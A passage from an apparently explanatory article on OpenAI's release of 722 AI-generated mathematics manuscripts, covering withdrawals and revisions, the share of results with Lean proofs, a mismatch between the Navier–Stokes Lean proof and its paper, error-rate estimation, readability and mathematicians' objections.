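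| Correction | Manuscripts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn because of the sign error | 1 | An argument in the proof fails |
| Withdrawn because it used the faulty construction | 2 | The proof loses something it depends on |
| Revised: repaired proofs | Not given | The result may stand, but the first proof did not establish it |
| Revised: corrected statements | Not given | The first version claimed something different |
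| Revised: clearer hypotheses and dependencies | Not given | Readers can see what the result assumes |
| Revised: obsolete citation | 1 | The mathematics may be unaffected |

Corrected statements matter most to anyone who has already used a result. Later work that relies on a theorem is still sound if only the proof was faulty, but it may be wrong if the theorem itself was false. Infobae cites a report that OpenAI had corrected manuscripts with flaws that invalidated their conclusions.

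Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found them, while Infobae credits outside experts with detecting the error behind the withdrawals. Both could be true if different people noticed different mistakes. If OpenAI's audit did find the problems within a day, running it before the release could have prevented the withdrawals.

The withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs, according to thezvi. Lean would have rejected a calculation with the wrong sign. It is unclear from the press accounts whether any of the 14 revised manuscripts had Lean proofs. A manuscript with a Lean proof could still have needed revision, because Lean checks the formal version and not the prose.

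### What the Lean proofs covered

After the withdrawals, Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 with a Lean proof and 216 without. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs. Infobae still gave 42% in late November, but it may have been repeating the October figure. The percentage excludes companion arguments and consequences, so a family whose main result has a Lean proof may still contain manuscripts that nobody has formalised.

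The share of manuscripts that are formally verified may also vary between fields. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. It is unclear whether he meant one of the 30 or one of the seven, but either share would be well below 42%.

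Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have first announced only the results that had Lean proofs. That would have held back the three withdrawn manuscripts, but it would also have delayed more than half of the main results, many of which may be correct. The delay might have been short for some, since OpenAI formalised a much more famous proof in 17 hours. It could have been long in fields where Lean's library lacks the necessary definitions.

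Readers of a formalised result still have to judge whether the statement is the intended one, whether the result is new and whether it matters. For example, OpenAI's earlier release in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented ten results on long-standing open problems, each with a formal proof that a computer could recheck, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes. Experts who spent days reading the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought that the October manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better.

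### A Lean proof that does not match its paper

OpenAI had announced its best-known result a month earlier, on 8 September. It said the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

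Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure and ν > 0 measures how viscous the fluid is. The problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's answer is that it doesn't, because a vortex can form and intensify until the flow breaks down after a finite time, as Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* explains. About 10,000 agents working in parallel found the solution in about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it in Lean took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

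It is easy to write a formal version of this problem that is far too weak. Take the flow

$$u = \frac{(x,\;y,\;-2z)}{1-t}, \qquad p = -\frac{x^2+y^2+z^2}{(1-t)^2}.$$

The flow is smooth at time 0, and its velocity becomes infinite as *t* approaches 1. It satisfies both equations. The left side of the first equals 2(*x*, *y*, *z*)/(1 − *t*)², which is −∇*p*, and Δ*u* is zero. But the fluid's speed increases with distance from the origin, so the flow has infinite energy from the start, and the Clay problem excludes such flows. If a Lean statement omitted the energy condition and required only a smooth flow that breaks down, this example would prove it in a few lines.

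A Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result therefore needs three separate checks.

1. Lean's kernel checks that the formal proof establishes the formal statement.
2. A person compares the formal statement with the Clay problem.
3. A person compares the formal proof with the argument in the paper.

A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the third step fails because the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Their study appeared on 6 October, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen still thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. If he is right, the first two checks succeed and the problem is solved, regardless of what is in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

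The mismatch matters even if the problem is solved, because mathematicians will try to learn from the paper how the flow breaks down. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked only the one without a written explanation. A gap in the paper would not cast doubt on the Lean proof, and the Lean check gives no assurance about the lemmas in the paper that other people may want to use.

The Clay Institute said the problem was "apparently" solved and that the proof still needed review, a long process under its rules. In early November, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument. The October manuscripts need the same comparisons, for roughly 156 main results instead of one.

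### Why the known errors give only a lower bound

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, because of serious failures. Another 14 were revised, bringing the total to 17, or 2.4%. Neither figure is an estimate of the error rate, since both include only errors that people have found. If people had found half of the faulty manuscripts, there would be 34 in total, and if they had found a tenth, there would be 170.

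The 17 corrections also date from the day after the release, when hardly anyone could have read much. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, of the University of Connecticut, found even going through the abstracts "overwhelming" because OpenAI's guide to the collection was about 40 pages long. The Purdue researchers allowed three days for reviewing each of their own agents' papers. At that rate, one person would need 2,166 working days, or more than eight years, to review all 722 manuscripts.

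thezvi argues that the model's checking must be good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found far more by now if the proofs were unreliable. This argument has some force for the famous results, which attract experts who know exactly where earlier attempts failed. It is weaker for the rest. Suppose that 10% of the manuscripts were faulty and experts had read 30 of them closely enough to notice. They would have found about three faulty ones, and another 69 or so would still be in the collection.

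Errors in the manuscripts are not independent. One wrong sign led to the withdrawal of three manuscripts, and Townsend was not surprised that an error had spread. A mistake in a more widely used result could lead to more withdrawals. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, so dividing by all 722 understates the withdrawal rate among unformalised manuscripts. If 58% of the manuscripts had no Lean proof, the rate for that group would be 0.7%.

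Two teams of readers could get a real estimate by checking the same manuscripts independently. If the first team finds *n*₁ faulty manuscripts, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

For instance, if the two teams found 20 and 15 faulty manuscripts, with five in common, they would have found 30 of an estimated 60, leaving about 30 undetected. The formula assumes that every faulty manuscript is equally easy to detect, but both teams would tend to notice the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, so the true total would probably be higher than 60.

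Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors that may be serious, and nothing in the record so far contradicts this.

### Proofs that experts could not read

Many of the manuscripts are hard to read, even for specialists. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, called some of them "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee, of Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and has promised better exposition in future releases.

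When a result has no Lean proof, referees must follow the argument to confirm it or find an error, so a manuscript they can't follow may remain neither accepted nor refuted. The manuscript on the Hodge conjecture was in this position in late November. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, nobody had yet verified the proof. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said in the same summary that the result had simplified his own work by removing some technical difficulties, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

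Kim's case shows why people may use a result before they understand it, because the theorem is useful to him if it is true, however hard its proof is. But any work that relies on it could inherit an error, as the two manuscripts that depended on the sign error did. A Lean proof would remove most of that risk without making the argument easier to understand.

Human rewriting can make AI-generated proofs easier to read. On the same day as the release, the physicist Nathaniel Craig, a visitor at OpenAI, posted a 123-page paper whose proofs came largely from GPT-6 Astra. Craig wrote some sections himself and extensively rewrote the model's proofs. *AI and Chiral Fermions* compares the sections he wrote to a good human paper, and describes the others as similar to the mass-released manuscripts but easier to read. This took a great deal of human effort for one paper, and nobody has offered to do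 the same for the 722 manuscripts.

Ana Caraiani, of Imperial College London, says that mathematics was never just about proving results, and that it also matters to know why they are true. On this view, an unreadable proof is unfinished even if Lean accepts it. But if OpenAI had waited until every manuscript was clear, Kim would not have had the result he is using. A reasonable compromise would be to publish unreadable proofs as claims and treat them as established only once Lean or a reader has confirmed them. OpenAI warned that unformalised results might have problems, but the warning was missing from many headlines.

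### Major advances, on paper

Several mathematicians thought the best results were extraordinary. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Earlier results had excluded zeros only from a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The Riemann hypothesis would lower the limit to 1/2. The zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below *x*. With a limit of 7/8, the error is at most about *x*<sup>7/8</sup>, ignoring factors that grow more slowly, while the Riemann hypothesis would reduce it to about *x*<sup>1/2</sup>. For *x* = 10<sup>80</sup>, these bounds are about 10<sup>70</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup>. Alex Kontorovich said that a person who proved the 7/8 limit would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

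Another manuscript is about multiplying large matrices. The standard method needs about *n*³ operations for two *n* × *n* matrices, and researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. The new claim is 2.25, an improvement that Steven Strogatz compared to Bob Beamon's record-breaking long jump. For *n* = one million, *n*<sup>2.37</sup> is about five times *n*<sup>2.25</sup>. But these formulas leave out constant factors, which can be enormous, and nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

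The computer scientist Scott Aaronson singled out a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If the proof is correct and P and NP are different, no fast method can beat the approximations already known for many optimisation problems. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. Michael Douglas, of Harvard University, said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

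Most of these reactions came within days, so they are judgements of what the results would be worth if correct. The same is true of an informal experiment in which Will Depue, an AI researcher, asked GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to rank the discoveries of the last three years. OpenAI's release accounted for 81% of one ranking, apparently GPT-6 Pro's, and 59% of Fable 5.1's top 100. The models could not have checked hundreds of proofs, so they probably ranked the claims by how important they sounded.

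Models can also wrongly reject correct results. thezvi reports that when people described the release to AI systems as a hypothetical, all the systems judged it a huge event, but some judged it impossible. A model grader that relies on plausibility would then be most likely to reject a correct proof when the result is surprising, which is also when the result is most valuable.

### Objections to the way OpenAI released the results

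Some mathematicians objected to the release itself. The Association for Human Mathematics said that publishing more than 700 files at once was a demonstration of power, not scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners had already signed a statement on 11 September saying that AI companies' efforts to solve mathematical problems as benchmarks were harming mathematics and its community.

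The Navier–Stokes announcement had caused much of this anger. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement that OpenAI had rushed it out without time to write it up properly or cite earlier work. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas secret. Even if every AI proof were correct, this would harm the field in a way that no test of an individual manuscript would detect.

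In September, OpenAI formed AGMAI, whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The group published its recommendations on 29 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* summarises several of them, and Mediafax also reports the group's request for formal proofs. OpenAI partly followed some of this advice.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did |
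|---|---|
| Publish promptly | Released 722 manuscripts at once, after saying in September that it had solved more than 100 problems without naming them |
| Use traditional academic channels | Used GitHub, and is looking for an alternative hosted by the community |
| Disclose the model, prompts and computing cost | Gave the average cost and ten summaries of reasoning, but not the model's name or the prompt for each problem |
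| Formalise proofs where possible | Provided Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |
| Avoid turning results into marketing | Presented the release as a service to mathematics, which critics dispute |

The group said that the mathematical community would have to analyse the results, and called publication a first step towards understanding them. OpenAI said it published the manuscripts to push the frontier of knowledge, allow further progress and give scientists better tools. It also said it would pay for workshops and conferences on the major results. These reasons are a fair argument for publishing, since a secret proof helps nobody outside the company, but a weaker one for publishing everything on one day. OpenAI could have released the manuscripts in batches, starting with those that had Lean proofs, to give experts time to read each batch before the next.

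### Checking before release

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October and immediately published the model's output for two of them. One extends a proof of the Kakeya conjecture to any number of dimensions. The conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. The other result disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems.

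The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics and the subject of another Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI says the model has proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it, decides what to do with it. This should reduce the risk of publishing a false proof, but it leaves five people to do work that many specialists could share. Nobody else can judge the claim until they finish. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians think such secrecy causes needless errors.

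In November, Alpöge, by then at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had obtained with Claude. 72news.ru relays a report that researchers verified it within about a week, but a second-hand report is weak evidence for such a major claim. If the proof is correct, the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 1/2, and therefore none above 7/8. OpenAI's claim about the zeta function would then be true, but the proof in its manuscript could still be faulty.
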